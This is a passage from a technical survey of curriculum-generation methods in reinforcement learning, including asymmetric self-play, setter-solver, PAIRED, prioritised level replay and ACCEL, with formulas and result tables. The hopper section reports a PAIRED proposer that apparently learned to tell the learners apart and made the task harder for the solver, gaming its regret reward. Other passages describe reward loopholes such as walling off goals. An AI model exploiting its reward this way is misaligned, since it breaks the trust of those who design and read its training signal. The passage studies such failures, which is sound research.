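| Valid, inside the area | 6 | 1 |
| Valid, outside the area | 3 | −2 |
| Invalid | 0 (Bob does not play) | 0 (Bob does not play) |

The penalty discourages goals outside the area, but Alice still gets more reward for one that Bob fails than for one inside it that he achieves. She therefore gains by going outside whenever this raises his failure rate by more than 60 percentage points. Bob gets a reward of 1 for each object he puts in place, loses it if he moves the object away again, and gets 5 more when everything is in place.

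Alice's reward no longer contains any time terms. It is close to the pure-failure reward, except that Alice shows each goal is achievable by reaching it herself. Plappert and colleagues also tried the time-based reward in their system and found very similar performance. This may be because Alice always acts for the same number of steps, so her time is the same for every goal. They note that the test compares two rewards within their system and is not a direct comparison with the 2017 method.

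Alice's performance has a second use. A task that Bob always fails would normally teach him nothing, but here a recorded solution exists. When Bob fails, the system labels Alice's actions as a demonstration of how to reach that goal and trains him to imitate them, a technique known as *behavioural cloning*. His total loss is

L = L_RL + 0.5 · L_clone

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss and L_clone is the loss for imitation. Bob does not imitate Alice on goals he has achieved, because she may have reached them by accident and by a clumsy route. The system also clips the imitation loss, which limits how far one update can change Bob's policy.

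Plappert and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and tested Bob on pushing, flipping, lifting and stacking one or two blocks. Without imitation, he failed every test task completely. Without clipping, he learned to lift and stack slightly more slowly and with some instability. When he also imitated Alice on goals he had achieved, learning to flip blocks became noticeably unstable. With one goal per episode instead of five, he learned much more slowly and less steadily.

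The full system also beat several hand-designed curricula, even though their policies trained directly on the test tasks and Bob did not. The best of these policies learned to push and flip a single block, but none learned to lift or stack. The comparison is weaker evidence for the value of Alice's choice of tasks than it first appears, because these policies had no demonstrations to imitate, and Bob failed just as badly without demonstrations.

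With far more computation and up to ten objects of varied shapes, Bob could do many tasks he had never trained on, including setting a table and arranging chess pieces. He still struggled to capture rolling balls and to stack more than three blocks. The method also needs a simulator, because Bob must start from exactly the same arrangement as Alice.

Jansonnie, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation*, used a similar game to build a set of reusable skills. Alice moves a 5-centimetre cube and earns 1 for a valid goal, plus 5 if Bob fails. A goal is valid only if the cube has moved and lies within a workspace 35 centimetres across. Goals outside the workspace incur a penalty and cannot earn the bonus for difficulty, which closes the loophole in the 2021 rewards. The penalty is a preference about which tasks are worth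 learning, and the designers have to write it by hand.

Bob's policy combines four basic skills. After the game, Jansonnie and colleagues froze these skills and, for each of six new tasks, trained a new controller to combine them. The controllers succeeded 98% of the time both at moving the cube past a wall and at putting it in a box, compared with 0% and 27% for Bob's original policy. The comparison favours the controllers because Bob's policy had no training on the new tasks. On a real robot, the success rate was 83% over 103 trials of moving the cube around a larger area and 59% over 36 trials with the wall.

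The skills transferred badly to a task in which the gripper was locked shut and the robot could only push. The controller succeeded 52% of the time, while policies trained from scratch reached 85%, or 92% with *hindsight experience replay*, which treats the state a failed attempt reached as if it had been the goal. Jansonnie and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the skills Bob learned in the game, which favour grasping.

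### Choosing goals without performing them

Alice cannot set a task until she can perform it. Du, Abbeel and Grover (2022), in *It Takes Four to Tango*, argue that this wastes many early episodes on simple and repetitive goals. In their tests on simulated control tasks, asymmetric self-play with imitation performed poorly, which they attribute to Alice's limitations. They ran each method only three times, and they were comparing it with their own method, which uses separate networks to propose goals.

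A proposer that only describes a task avoids this limit but loses the proof that a solution exists. This affects the language-model systems that later adopted the idea, because writing a question does not show that anyone can answer it. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) adapts the 2021 game to written questions, and *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* also describes its method as asymmetric self-play.

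Two earlier systems for robots and simulated worlds generate goals directly and use other means to keep them achievable. *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses a *generative adversarial network*, in which a generator network learns to produce examples that a discriminator network accepts. The discriminator learns to recognise goals that the solver reaches between 10% and 90% of the time. The lower bound excludes goals that give the solver too little reward to learn from, and the upper bound keeps it from repeatedly practising goals it has mastered. Most goals received at most four attempts, so in practice the range includes any goal with at least one success and one failure, the same rule that *DAPO* applies to prompts.

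One third of the training goals came from earlier rounds, to stop the solver from forgetting how to reach them. Only about 20% of the training goals fell within the band, but that share held steady as the solver improved. A simulated four-legged robot learned to reach positions in a maze faster than it did with asymmetric self-play, even without counting Alice's training steps.

Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Automated curricula through setter-solver interactions*, split the proposer's job into three explicit terms. A *setter* S turns random noise z and a requested success rate f into a goal g = S(z, f). A *judge* J learns to predict from past attempts how likely the solver is to reach a given goal. The setter's loss is the sum of these terms:

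| Term | Loss | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | −log p(S⁻¹(g, f)), for goals g that the solver has reached | Goals that no solver could reach |
| Feasibility | (J(g) − log(f / (1 − f)))² | Goals that are all too easy or too hard for the current solver |
| Coverage | log p(g) | Repetition of a few goals |

The validity term uses S⁻¹ to recover the noise that would have produced a goal the solver has reached, and makes the setter more likely to generate similar goals. It does this whether or not the solver was aiming for the goal it reached. The feasibility term trains the setter to generate goals whose success rate, as predicted by the judge, matches the requested rate f. Because f is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the solver receives a mixture of easy and hard goals. The coverage term penalises goals that the setter already produces often.

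In a simulated room where the solver had to bring two requested colours side by side into view, removing any one of the three terms made performance substantially worse. The setter's goals became much less varied without the coverage term, but when that was the only term, most goals were impossible or too hard for the current solver. Simpler tasks did not need all three. When the solver had to find only one colour, several combinations were enough, and in a grid world where objects combine into new ones, the feasibility term mainly made results more consistent.

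Racanière and colleagues also ran a version of the earlier adversarial method on the colour tasks, where it drifted toward goals that were too easy. They suggest that its discriminator needed most of its capacity to recognise impossible goals and had little left for judging difficulty. Their own setter also needed a safeguard against trivial goals, so in the grid world an episode in which the solver picked up no object could not earn a reward or count towards validity.

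None of the three terms measures whether a goal is worth learning. Racanière and colleagues give the example of teaching a self-driving car to do flips, which would be difficult and new but not very useful. When the designers know which goals they want, a fourth term can steer the setter toward them. In one test, the desired goals were pairs of bright colours that a random policy rarely finds. A solver trained only on those goals learned nothing. With the three-term setter, the solver eventually learned them, and with the fourth term added, it learned them much sooner.

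## Rewarding regret: how PAIRED works

Alice shows that a task is possible by performing it before Bob tries. In PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), a second solver attempts the task instead, so the proposer doesn't have to perform the tasks it builds. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced the method in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). They also described the general problem it addresses, which they named *unsupervised environment design*.

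A developer starts with a simulator and leaves some of its values unspecified, such as the positions of walls in a maze or the extra forces acting on a robot. The proposer supplies the missing values, written θ, and each complete choice of values gives one task, or *level*. Some values stay fixed for a whole episode, while others can change at every step. Formally, the proposer is a rule that takes the solver's current policy and returns a probability distribution over θ. The solver trains on levels from that distribution, its policy changes, and the rule then returns a new distribution. The developer still decides what can vary, but no longer has to work out how often each variation should occur.

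### Three rules for choosing tasks

Dennis and colleagues compare three objectives for the proposer. Each matches a classical rule for deciding when nobody can assign probabilities to the possible situations.

*Domain randomisation* draws θ uniformly at random, regardless of the solver's performance. It corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, under which all possibilities are treated as equally likely and the best policy is the one with the highest average return. In a maze, random walls rarely form rooms or corridors, so the solver gets little practice at navigating them.

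*Minimax training* rewards the proposer for lowering the solver's return. It corresponds to Wald's maximin principle, which picks the policy with the best worst case. This is again the pure-failure reward, which the proposer maximizes by walling off the goal.

PAIRED rewards the proposer for raising the solver's regret. The corresponding decision rule is Savage's *minimax regret*, which selects the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across levels.

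A small example from the paper's appendix separates the last two rules. There are two policies and two levels, and any return of 75 or more counts as success:

| Policy | Return on level 1 | Return on level 2 | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Minimax regret picks policy B, but maximin picks policy A, which never succeeds, because B scores one point lower on a level that neither can solve.

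Maximising the average score can also favour a policy that fails on one level over one that succeeds on all of them. In the second example, one policy earns 75 on each of five levels, while five specialists each earn 0 on a different level and 100 on the other four. Every specialist has a uniform average of 80, which beats the reliable policy's 75. Reweighting the levels does not help, because under any fixed weights at least one specialist still averages 80 or more. Minimax regret selects the reliable policy, because its largest regret is only 25, against 100 for each specialist.

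Dennis and colleagues prove this under three conditions. Every return must fall into either a success band or a failure band, the gap C between the bands must be wider than either band, and at least one policy must succeed on every level where success is possible. Minimax regret then always selects a policy that does so. Such a policy's return is always in the same band as the best possible return, and each band is narrower than C, so its regret is always less than C. A policy that fails a solvable level has a regret of at least C on that level, so it cannot minimize the maximum regret.

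### Three learners and one score

Nobody knows the best achievable return on a level that a proposer has just invented. PAIRED therefore trains an *antagonist*, a second learner whose return stands in for it. Dennis and colleagues call the proposer the adversary and the solver the protagonist. Each round has four steps:

1. The proposer generates a level.
2. The solver and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
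3. The system estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the solver's average return.
4. The proposer and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, and the solver receives its negative.

The antagonist is thus the proposer's ally. Both earn more when the antagonist does well and the solver does badly.

The two maze-runners can train on either regret or the ordinary reward for reaching the goal. Both give them the same incentive, because neither runner controls the other's return. Dennis and colleagues tried both and found that the solver learned to complete more complex mazes with the ordinary reward, perhaps because regret is noisy and varies with the other learner's luck. Their tests on unfamiliar mazes, however, used solvers trained on regret. The proposer's reward in both setups was the regret estimate, with negative values set to zero.

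Their maze reward makes the incentives easy to calculate. A learner that reaches the goal earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit), and one that never reaches it earns nothing. Suppose the limit is 250 steps and each learner takes the same number of steps whenever it succeeds:

| Maze | Antagonist's best return | Solver's average return | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial: both reach the goal in 5 steps | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0 |
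| Impossible: walls enclose the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the antagonist succeeds, in 25 steps | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Only the antagonist succeeds, in 100 steps | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| The 25-step maze, once the solver succeeds half the time | 0.91 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| The 25-step maze, once both always succeed | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 |

Trivial and impossible mazes earn the proposer nothing, because the two learners do equally well on the first and equally badly on the second. Among the mazes that only the antagonist can solve, shorter ones earn more. *PAIRED* (Jaques and Dennis, 2021) explains the curriculum by supposing that the antagonist is perfect and the solver always scores zero. The regret is then the antagonist's return, which is higher on easier mazes because the antagonist finishes them sooner. The proposer therefore moves to easier mazes until the solver begins to succeed. The regret on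 those mazes then shrinks, and the proposer has to look for slightly harder ones.

As in the original game between Alice and Bob, the target is the quickest task that the solver cannot yet do. This target depends on a reward for speed. If every success earned 1, the proposer would earn the same amount from the 25-step and 100-step mazes, and the reward would not favour the easier one.

Comparing a best return with an average also matters more than it might seem. Suppose returns are 0 or 1, and the antagonist is no better than the solver, so both succeed with probability p on each of n attempts. The antagonist's best return then averages 1 − (1 − p)^n, the solver's average return is p in expectation, and the proposer earns

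1 − p − (1 − p)^n

This is exactly the average solve-rate reward in *Absolute Zero*. Subtracting one average from the other would give the proposer no reward here, even though both learners still have plenty to learn. Dennis and colleagues chose the best-minus-average estimate because it reduced noise and credited difficult but solvable levels more accurately.

### The equilibrium theorem and its assumptions

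The main theorem about PAIRED assumes that training has reached a Nash equilibrium, in which none of the three learners can do better by changing its own policy alone. It also assumes that the proposer and the antagonist could not do better by changing their policies together. Under those assumptions, the solver's policy has the smallest worst-case regret of any policy available to it. The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach such an equilibrium.

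The second assumption lets the proof treat the proposer and the antagonist as one player. That player receives the regret and the solver receives the negative of the regret, so the game is zero-sum. At an equilibrium of such a game, each player's strategy has the best possible worst case, so the solver's strategy minimizes its maximum regret (minimax regret).

Adding the conditions about success and failure gives a stronger guarantee. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states that at equilibrium, the solver must be able to solve every solvable level. This still requires that one policy can succeed on all of them, which is demanding when the solver sees only part of its surroundings. If two levels look identical until the solver must go left or right, and the safe direction in one is fatal in the other, each level is solvable but no single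 policy reliably solves both.

The assumption that the proposer and antagonist can change together is also necessary. Suppose the proposer always walls off the goal, and the solver and antagonist both stand still in every maze. Neither can gain by moving, because the goal is unreachable. The proposer cannot gain by opening the maze, because the antagonist would still stand still. This is a Nash equilibrium in which no agent has learned anything. It breaks only if the proposer opens a path and the antagonist starts walking down it at the same time.

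Dennis and colleagues prove without that assumption that, at any Nash equilibrium, the solver does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. If it did worse on some level, the proposer could earn a positive reward by choosing that level, but the solver can always hold the regret to zero by copying the antagonist's policy. The three stuck learners satisfy this result even though both maze-runners score zero on every level, because it guarantees the solver's performance only relative to the antagonist's.

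In practice all three learners are neural networks, and *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) argues that the theory therefore describes a different game from the one PAIRED plays. The analysis gives the solver a finite list of deterministic policies, whereas PAIRED trains networks that choose actions partly at random. The minimax theorem cited in the proof also assumes a payoff that is convex in one side's choices and concave in the other's. PAIRED's payoff is neither when the choices are network parameters, so the theorem does not apply, and training is unlikely to converge to a Nash equilibrium.

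The theorem's conclusion would still hold at an exact equilibrium despite this objection, because any equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives both sides their best worst case, whatever the shape of the payoff. But the theory cannot guarantee that an equilibrium exists or that training will find it. The proposer and the antagonist also take separate small gradient steps instead of searching for joint improvements, so they can stay stuck in a position that only a coordinated change would escape.

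Monette and colleagues recover a convergence guarantee by replacing the generator network with a probability distribution over a finite set of levels and adding a reward for keeping that distribution spread out. But their theorem guarantees only a policy that small changes would barely improve, and the version they recommend in practice departs from the theorem's assumptions. Other designers dropped the antagonist because, according to *PACE* (2026), training one is inefficient.

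### Mazes and a hopping robot

Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED in a grid of 13 by 13 free tiles. The proposer placed the solver, then the goal, then up to 50 wall blocks. The solver saw only a 5-by-5 patch of the grid and the direction it was facing. They compared PAIRED with three baselines: domain randomisation, minimax training with the same proposer but no antagonist, and a version of minimax training that drew proposers and solvers from small populations. Each method had five training runs.

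Only PAIRED kept lengthening the mazes that its solver could complete. Its proposer began with few walls and short paths, then added walls and lengthened the paths as both learners improved. Solvers trained with the two minimax methods did about as well as those trained with domain randomisation.

The curriculum could fail to start, though. In one variant, the proposer moved through the grid tile by tile and chose what to put on each one. The solver's average completed path was about 2 steps long, compared with about 15 for the standard version. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained proposer of this kind produces mostly impossible mazes, so both learners fail and the regret is zero. Zero is the intended reward for an impossible maze, but it doesn't show the proposer how to improve. The researchers advise making sure that a random proposer can already produce feasible levels.

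The solvers then attempted mazes that people had designed, with no further training. All the methods did well in a lightly altered version of the training grid, although minimax was noticeably worse when there were 50 blocks. In the 16-room, Labyrinth and Maze environments, which need long routes around walls, PAIRED was well ahead. The success rates on the last two were:

| Test | PAIRED | Minimax | Domain randomisation |
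|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure covers 50 attempts, ten by the solver from each of the five runs, so 18% means nine successes. The PAIRED solvers did much better than the baselines but still failed most of the time.

Dennis and colleagues also tried two ways of getting a stronger antagonist. One trained a population of learners and compared the best with the average, while the other trained two learners and treated whichever scored higher on a level as the antagonist. Both solved less complex mazes and transferred less well than the original method, though still better than minimax and domain randomisation. The researchers attribute this to the proposer being unable to learn to coordinate with an antagonist whose identity keeps changing.

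In the second environment, a simulated one-legged robot learned to hop while the proposer applied extra torque to its joints at every step. The proposer did not interfere for the first 100 training iterations. Over the next 300, its strength rose from a tenth of the robot's to equal the robot's. The minimax proposer could then make hopping impossible, and the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there. The PAIRED proposer kept the task feasible, and its robot performed better when the experimenters later changed the robot's mass and friction.

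The hopper proposer saw only the time step, not the robot's position, and it applied the same torques to the solver and the antagonist. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of unexpected behaviour, describes an attempt without these restrictions, in which the PAIRED proposer could change a joint's resistance during the episode. Training did not work. The proposer appeared to tell the two learners apart, pushing much harder against the solver and making the task easier for the antagonist.

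The researchers never fully established how it did this. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the two learners had come to visit different states, so the proposer could tell from the robot's current position which one was moving. The antagonist might also have learned to return to states that identified it. Either way, the proposer earned a large reward for a gap it had created. The difference in returns estimates regret only when both learners face the same level, and a proposer that reacts during the episode can give them different levels.

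### Building websites for a form-filling agent

*Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (Gur, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) applies PAIRED to an agent that fills in web forms. The proposer builds a website by placing elements on one or more pages, choosing from 40 kinds such as text boxes, menus and product carousels. Of these, 26 are active, meaning each adds a piece of information the agent has to enter correctly. The others are distractions or navigation. The agent earns 1 for completing the task and −1 for failing, with partial credit for correct entries and a small penalty for each step.

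The original PAIRED algorithm failed to learn here. One reason is that the two agents scored almost the same early in training, so the regret was close to zero. Gur and colleagues made two changes. The first lets either agent serve as the antagonist. If the two agents earn returns R₁ and R₂, the estimate becomes

regret = max(R₁, R₂) − (R₁ + R₂) / 2

which equals half the absolute difference between the returns. The original estimate earns the proposer nothing when the solver overtakes the antagonist, whereas the new one rewards any website on which the two differ.

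This is essentially the variant that did worse in the mazes, but it clearly beat the original on websites. The two results do not show which is better in general. A fixed antagonist can coordinate with the proposer but can also stop improving, and which effect matters more may depend on the task.

If both agents fail equally, half of zero is still zero. The second change therefore adds a difficulty incentive. At each step, the proposer can choose to skip, which adds no element to the site. Training lowers this extra loss:

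L_budget = R_best × Σ log π(skip)

Here R_best is the better agent's return, π(skip) is the probability that the proposer skips, and the sum runs over the proposer's design steps. The proposer reduces the loss by skipping less when R_best is positive, which adds elements to the websites, and by skipping more when R_best is negative, which makes them simpler. Unlike regret, this loss gives the proposer a direction for changing the websites when both agents are failing.

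With both changes, the agent completed more than 80% of the easiest test tasks, on websites it had never seen. Jaques and Dennis report an overall success rate of 75%, four times that of the strongest curriculum baseline.

A fuller version followed in Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, CoDE, compares the best agent's average return with the average of a whole population, and gives the proposer

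(1 − α) × regret + α × difficulty incentive

The basic difficulty incentive depends on N, the number of elements on the site, and N_max, the largest number allowed. It is +N/N_max when the best agent's return is above an upper threshold, −N/N_max when it is below a lower one, and zero in between. Adding elements therefore increases the reward if at least one agent's return stays above the upper threshold, but increases the penalty if every agent's return falls below the lower one.

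The 2022 paper also explains why regret alone might not produce a curriculum on these tasks. Suppose that every website is solvable and that success earns the same reward however long it takes. The best achievable return is then constant, so the true regret is highest where the solver is most likely to fail, which makes regret equivalent to the pure-failure reward. If an untrained agent makes each of N correct moves with probability p, it finishes with probability roughly p^N, so the proposer maximises regret by adding as many elements as it can. PAIRED's estimate offers some protection because the antagonist would also fail such a long task, but the proposer's reward would then be zero.

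On the hand-built test websites, CoDE beat both PAIRED and a proposer that earned its reward from the change in one agent's score between training steps:

| Test website | Change in score | PAIRED | CoDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | 23% | 20% | 92% |
| Address | 15% | 8% | 98% |
| Payment | 7% | 16% | 93% |
| Flight booking | 2% | 20% | 95% |
| Shopping | 6% | 6% | 95% |

For a fair comparison, CoDE's population had only two agents, like PAIRED's. In a separate grid world with keys, doors and boxes, where reward was rare, CoDE solved 45% of tasks and PAIRED 16%.

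Much of the gain came from the difficulty incentive, and increasing its weight α consistently improved results on the websites. On easier tasks such as payment, the incentive was enough without a regret term, although combining the two worked better on complicated tasks. So the jump from 20% to 95% on flight booking is not mainly evidence for regret. CoDE also uses information that PAIRED does not, namely that more elements generally make a website harder and that every website the proposer can build has a solution. Gur and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty will not always be so easy to count, and their early tests suggest that the incentive does not suit tasks with an unreachable goal or no goal.

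The incentive also needed careful tuning. In one configuration, raising the return that counted as success from −0.2 to 0.2 cut the success rate on flight booking from 87% to 10%, because the proposer then added complexity only when the agents were already doing very well. The 95% figure comes from test websites built from the same 40 kinds of element as the training ones. When Gur and colleagues trained the system on 3,500 elements from 200 real websites and tested it on others, the agent completed between 44% and 63% of login tasks, depending on their difficulty, and between 9% and 23% of payments.

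## How regret estimates fail and what replaced them

PAIRED's estimate of the solver's regret leaves out any return that the antagonist also fails to achieve:

true regret − estimated regret = best achievable return − antagonist's return

Suppose a maze allows a return of 0.9, and the solver and the antagonist both average 0.3. The solver's true regret is 0.6, but the antagonist's average minus the solver's is 0, the same as for a maze with no path to the goal. If the solver then improves to 0.5 while the antagonist stays at 0.3, the difference is −0.2, although the solver could still gain 0.4. PAIRED's best-minus-average estimate reduces this problem, but a reward of zero still doesn't let the proposer distinguish this maze from an impossible one.

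### When the antagonist runs ahead

A large gap between the learners can also lead to a bad curriculum. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) tested PAIRED on a car-racing game in which the proposer draws a track by placing 12 control points. The proposer found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and training on them left the solver driving badly even on simple tracks. The proposer could then earn its reward from simple tracks, so the tracks became less complex over time.

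Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, examined the same failure. After 5 million steps, the solver still could not drive simple round tracks that the antagonist found easy, even though both used the same algorithm and trained on the same tracks. The regret estimate was correctly high, since the tracks were solvable and the solver was far from its best. High regret shows that improvement is possible, but the solver may still be unable to achieve it.

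They also found that the proposer explores poorly and settles early on a narrow set of designs, a problem they call *entropy collapse*. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its choices. The collapse happens because a maze has 169 cells and the proposer receives no reward until it has finished the whole layout. In one maze experiment, its levels became steadily emptier.

Mediratta and colleagues tried two remedies, separately and together. The first gave the proposer and both learners an entropy bonus. The second was behavioural cloning, which Plappert and colleagues had used to teach Bob from Alice's solutions. One-way cloning trains the solver to imitate the antagonist, and two-way cloning also trains the antagonist to imitate the solver. The last row of the table shows the selection method, described below, that they compared against in each test.

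| Method | Test mazes solved, after training with 25 blocks | Test mazes solved, after training with 0–60 blocks | Mean return on 20 Formula 1 tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PAIRED | 24% | 21% | 26 |
| Entropy bonus | 45% | 52% | 498 |
| One-way cloning | 18% | 49% | 129 |
| Two-way cloning | 18% | 11% | 220 |
| Entropy bonus and one-way cloning | 59% | 47% | 386 |
| Entropy bonus and two-way cloning | 39% | 45% | 641 |
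| Selection method | 64% (robust PLR) | 61% (ACCEL) | 531 (robust PLR) |

The entropy bonus helped in all three tests, but cloning alone sometimes made the results worse. The best PAIRED variant used a different combination in each test, so a developer would have to tune the method for each environment. The researchers tuned their settings on three of the mazes and three of the tracks used in the final tests, which favours the modified versions. This overlap cannot explain the racing result, because the best version beat the selection method on 19 of the 20 tracks.

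In a further experiment, Mediratta and colleagues replaced the learned proposer with random edits to existing levels, but still scored each level by the gap between antagonist and solver. This did worse than ACCEL, which edits levels the same way but scores them without an antagonist.

### Choosing from random levels

*Prioritised level replay* (PLR) removes both the learned proposer and the antagonist. It keeps a buffer of the highest-scoring levels. With probability q, the solver trains on a stored level, chosen by its score and how long ago the solver last played it. Otherwise the solver tries a new randomly generated level, which enters the buffer if its score is high enough.

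The original version scored a level by how badly the solver had predicted its own return there, in either direction. Jiang and colleagues replaced this with two scores that are meant to approximate regret. Both rely on the *value function* V(o), a network's prediction of the return the solver will collect from observation o onward. For an attempt lasting T steps, the scores are

positive value loss = (1/T) Σₜ max(0, Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)^(k−t) δₖ)

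maximum Monte Carlo = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(oₜ))

In the first formula, δₖ = rₖ + γV(oₖ₊₁) − V(oₖ) is how much better step k turned out than the network predicted. The discount γ and the weight λ reduce the influence of later steps. The score averages how far results exceeded predictions, counting any shortfall as zero. In the second formula, R_max is the highest return the solver has achieved on that level, and it replaces the antagonist's return.

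Plain PLR trains the solver on both stored and random levels, which weakens the minimax-regret guarantee. Jiang and colleagues model this as a game with two teachers. One maximises regret and supplies a share q of the levels, while the other supplies random levels for the remaining share. The solver may then accept a worse result on a hard level in exchange for small gains on many random ones. At a Nash equilibrium, its worst-case regret exceeds the lowest possible value by at most

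2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − q)

where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and q is 0.5, this limit is 1. That guarantees nothing, because regret cannot exceed 1 anyway. At q = 0.95, the limit is 0.1.

*Robust PLR* removes the excess by having the solver attempt random levels only to score them, without updating its policy. The regret-maximising teacher then supplies all the training levels, which restores the two-player game from the PAIRED theory. That theory's guarantee still assumes that training reaches an equilibrium and that the scores equal the true regret.

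Training on less data also worked better in the experiments. On the racing tracks, with q = 0.5, robust PLR beat plain PLR while making half as many updates. In the mazes, robust PLR beat both plain PLR and training on random levels when all three made the same number of updates. Both versions of PLR needed far fewer than 250 million steps to surpass the results PAIRED reached after 3 billion. However, Monette and colleagues write that selection methods tend to work best when the solver also trains on some unfiltered random levels, which the theory advises against.

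Jiang and colleagues also gave PAIRED a replay buffer for each learner. This improved its racing results substantially, but PAIRED still did worse than training on random tracks.

### Editing the levels that score well

Random search works only if the generator produces useful levels often enough. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, a method that makes the search less random. After the solver trains on a stored level, ACCEL makes a few random changes to it, such as adding a wall or moving the goal. The solver attempts the edited level without learning from it, and the level enters the buffer if its positive value loss is high. In the maze experiments, ACCEL started with empty rooms and built complex mazes through successive edits.

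Making new levels by editing useful ones relies on the assumption that a small edit changes regret only slightly, so the edited levels are often useful too. An edit can also make a level that is too hard a little easier, or make a mastered level require a different route.

ACCEL's solvers completed 53% of attempts at mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, far larger than any they had trained on. PLR's solvers completed 25%, and the other methods failed. In a second environment, where a simulated two-legged robot walked over stumps, pits and rough ground, ACCEL completed 65% of attempts on a standard difficult course, compared with 21% for PLR. On the most extreme terrain, ACCEL completed 12% and PLR 1%. Editing levels helped in both environments, and starting from simple levels mattered more for the robot than in the mazes.

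On the smaller test mazes, Parker-Holder and colleagues reported an almost perfect aggregate solve rate for ACCEL, but Mediratta and colleagues later measured an average of 61%. They point out that the original evaluation ran several episodes in parallel, which gave short episodes a better chance of being counted. Successful attempts end early while failures last until the time limit, so this would inflate the solve rate. The same bias would affect the methods ACCEL was compared with, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the percentages.

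### Regret that training cannot remove

Even a perfect measure of regret can select useless levels. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the solver. The goal is at the left end of one and the right end of the other. The solver earns 1 for finding the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong end, so guessing earns 0 on average. A policy that knew which maze it was in would earn 1, so the solver's regret on each maze is 1, and training cannot lower it on both.

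In this example, ordinary mazes have a regret of at most 0.9. A proposer that maximises regret therefore sets only T-mazes once the solver is guessing, even if the solver hasn't yet learned the ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*.

They isolate the problem in a game with six levels, in which the solver sees one observation and chooses action A or B. When every level has its own observation, minimax-regret training finds the best action on all six. In the second version, the levels share observations in pairs. The first number in each cell below is the reward on one level of the pair, and the second is the reward on the other:

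| Observation | Rewards for A | Rewards for B | Best probability of choosing A | Lowest possible worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.1, +0.7 | +0.1, −0.7 | 0.875 | 0.175 |
| Second | −0.7, +0.1 | +0.7, −0.1 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| Third | −1, +1 | +1, −1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The last two columns follow from the rewards. If the solver chooses A with probability a after the first observation, its regret is 0.2a on one level and 1.4(1 − a) on the other. The worst-case regret is lowest when the two are equal, at a = 0.875.

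The lowest possible worst-case regret in the whole game is 1, because of the third pair, so the minimax-regret rule treats any policy that keeps its regret at or below 1 on the other four levels as equally good. A solver that chooses at random after the first observation still satisfies the rule, although its regret on one level is 0.7, four times the achievable 0.175. In the experiment, the proposer soon proposed only the third pair, and the solver never reached its best policy on the other levels.

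The proposed remedy is a stricter objective called *Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret*, which works in stages:

1. Train the solver and the proposer until they reach a minimax-regret equilibrium.
2. Fix the solver's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels the proposer used, and remove those levels from the game.
3. Find a new equilibrium on the remaining levels, and repeat until none are left.

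In the small game, the first stage fixes an even guess after the third observation, and later stages train the solver on the other two observations. Beukman and colleagues prove that each stage preserves the original worst-case guarantee and never raises the worst-case regret on the remaining levels. The final policy may still not be optimal on those levels, because they can share early observations with levels where the solver's behaviour is already fixed.

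Their practical version, ReMiDi, runs robust PLR for a fixed period and then starts a new buffer. It rejects any new level on which the solver's experience would be indistinguishable from its experience on a level already covered. One test was a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. The system could show the solver the correct lever or hide it, and hiding it multiplied the rewards and penalties by ten. Robust PLR, using exact regret, trained its solver almost entirely on levels that hid the answer. Solvers trained with either method guessed correctly about once in 64 attempts when the answer was hidden, but only the one trained with ReMiDi learned to pull the correct lever when it was visible.

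Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to produce irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that it had rarely caused trouble in earlier benchmarks, partly, they suggest, because existing methods measure regret too inaccurately to concentrate on levels where it is irreducible. ReMiDi also requires a way to determine which experiences are possible on earlier levels, which may be impractical outside simple environments.

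### What the scores were measuring

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked how inaccurate the usual scores are. They trained a solver with PLR in JaxNav, a simulation of a robot that navigates by measuring its distance to nearby obstacles. They then collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly across success rates p from 0 to 1, and compared each level's regret scores with its learnability, p(1 − p).

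Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was noisy enough to favour many levels that the solver had already mastered. The paper's abstract contains the stronger claim that the regret approximations correlate with success rate instead of regret.

The levels that each method stored during training are clearer evidence:

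| Method and score | Mean learnability (maximum 0.25) | Mean success rate | Median success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR, positive value loss | 0.01 | 85% | 96% |
| PLR, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.02 | 84% | 98% |
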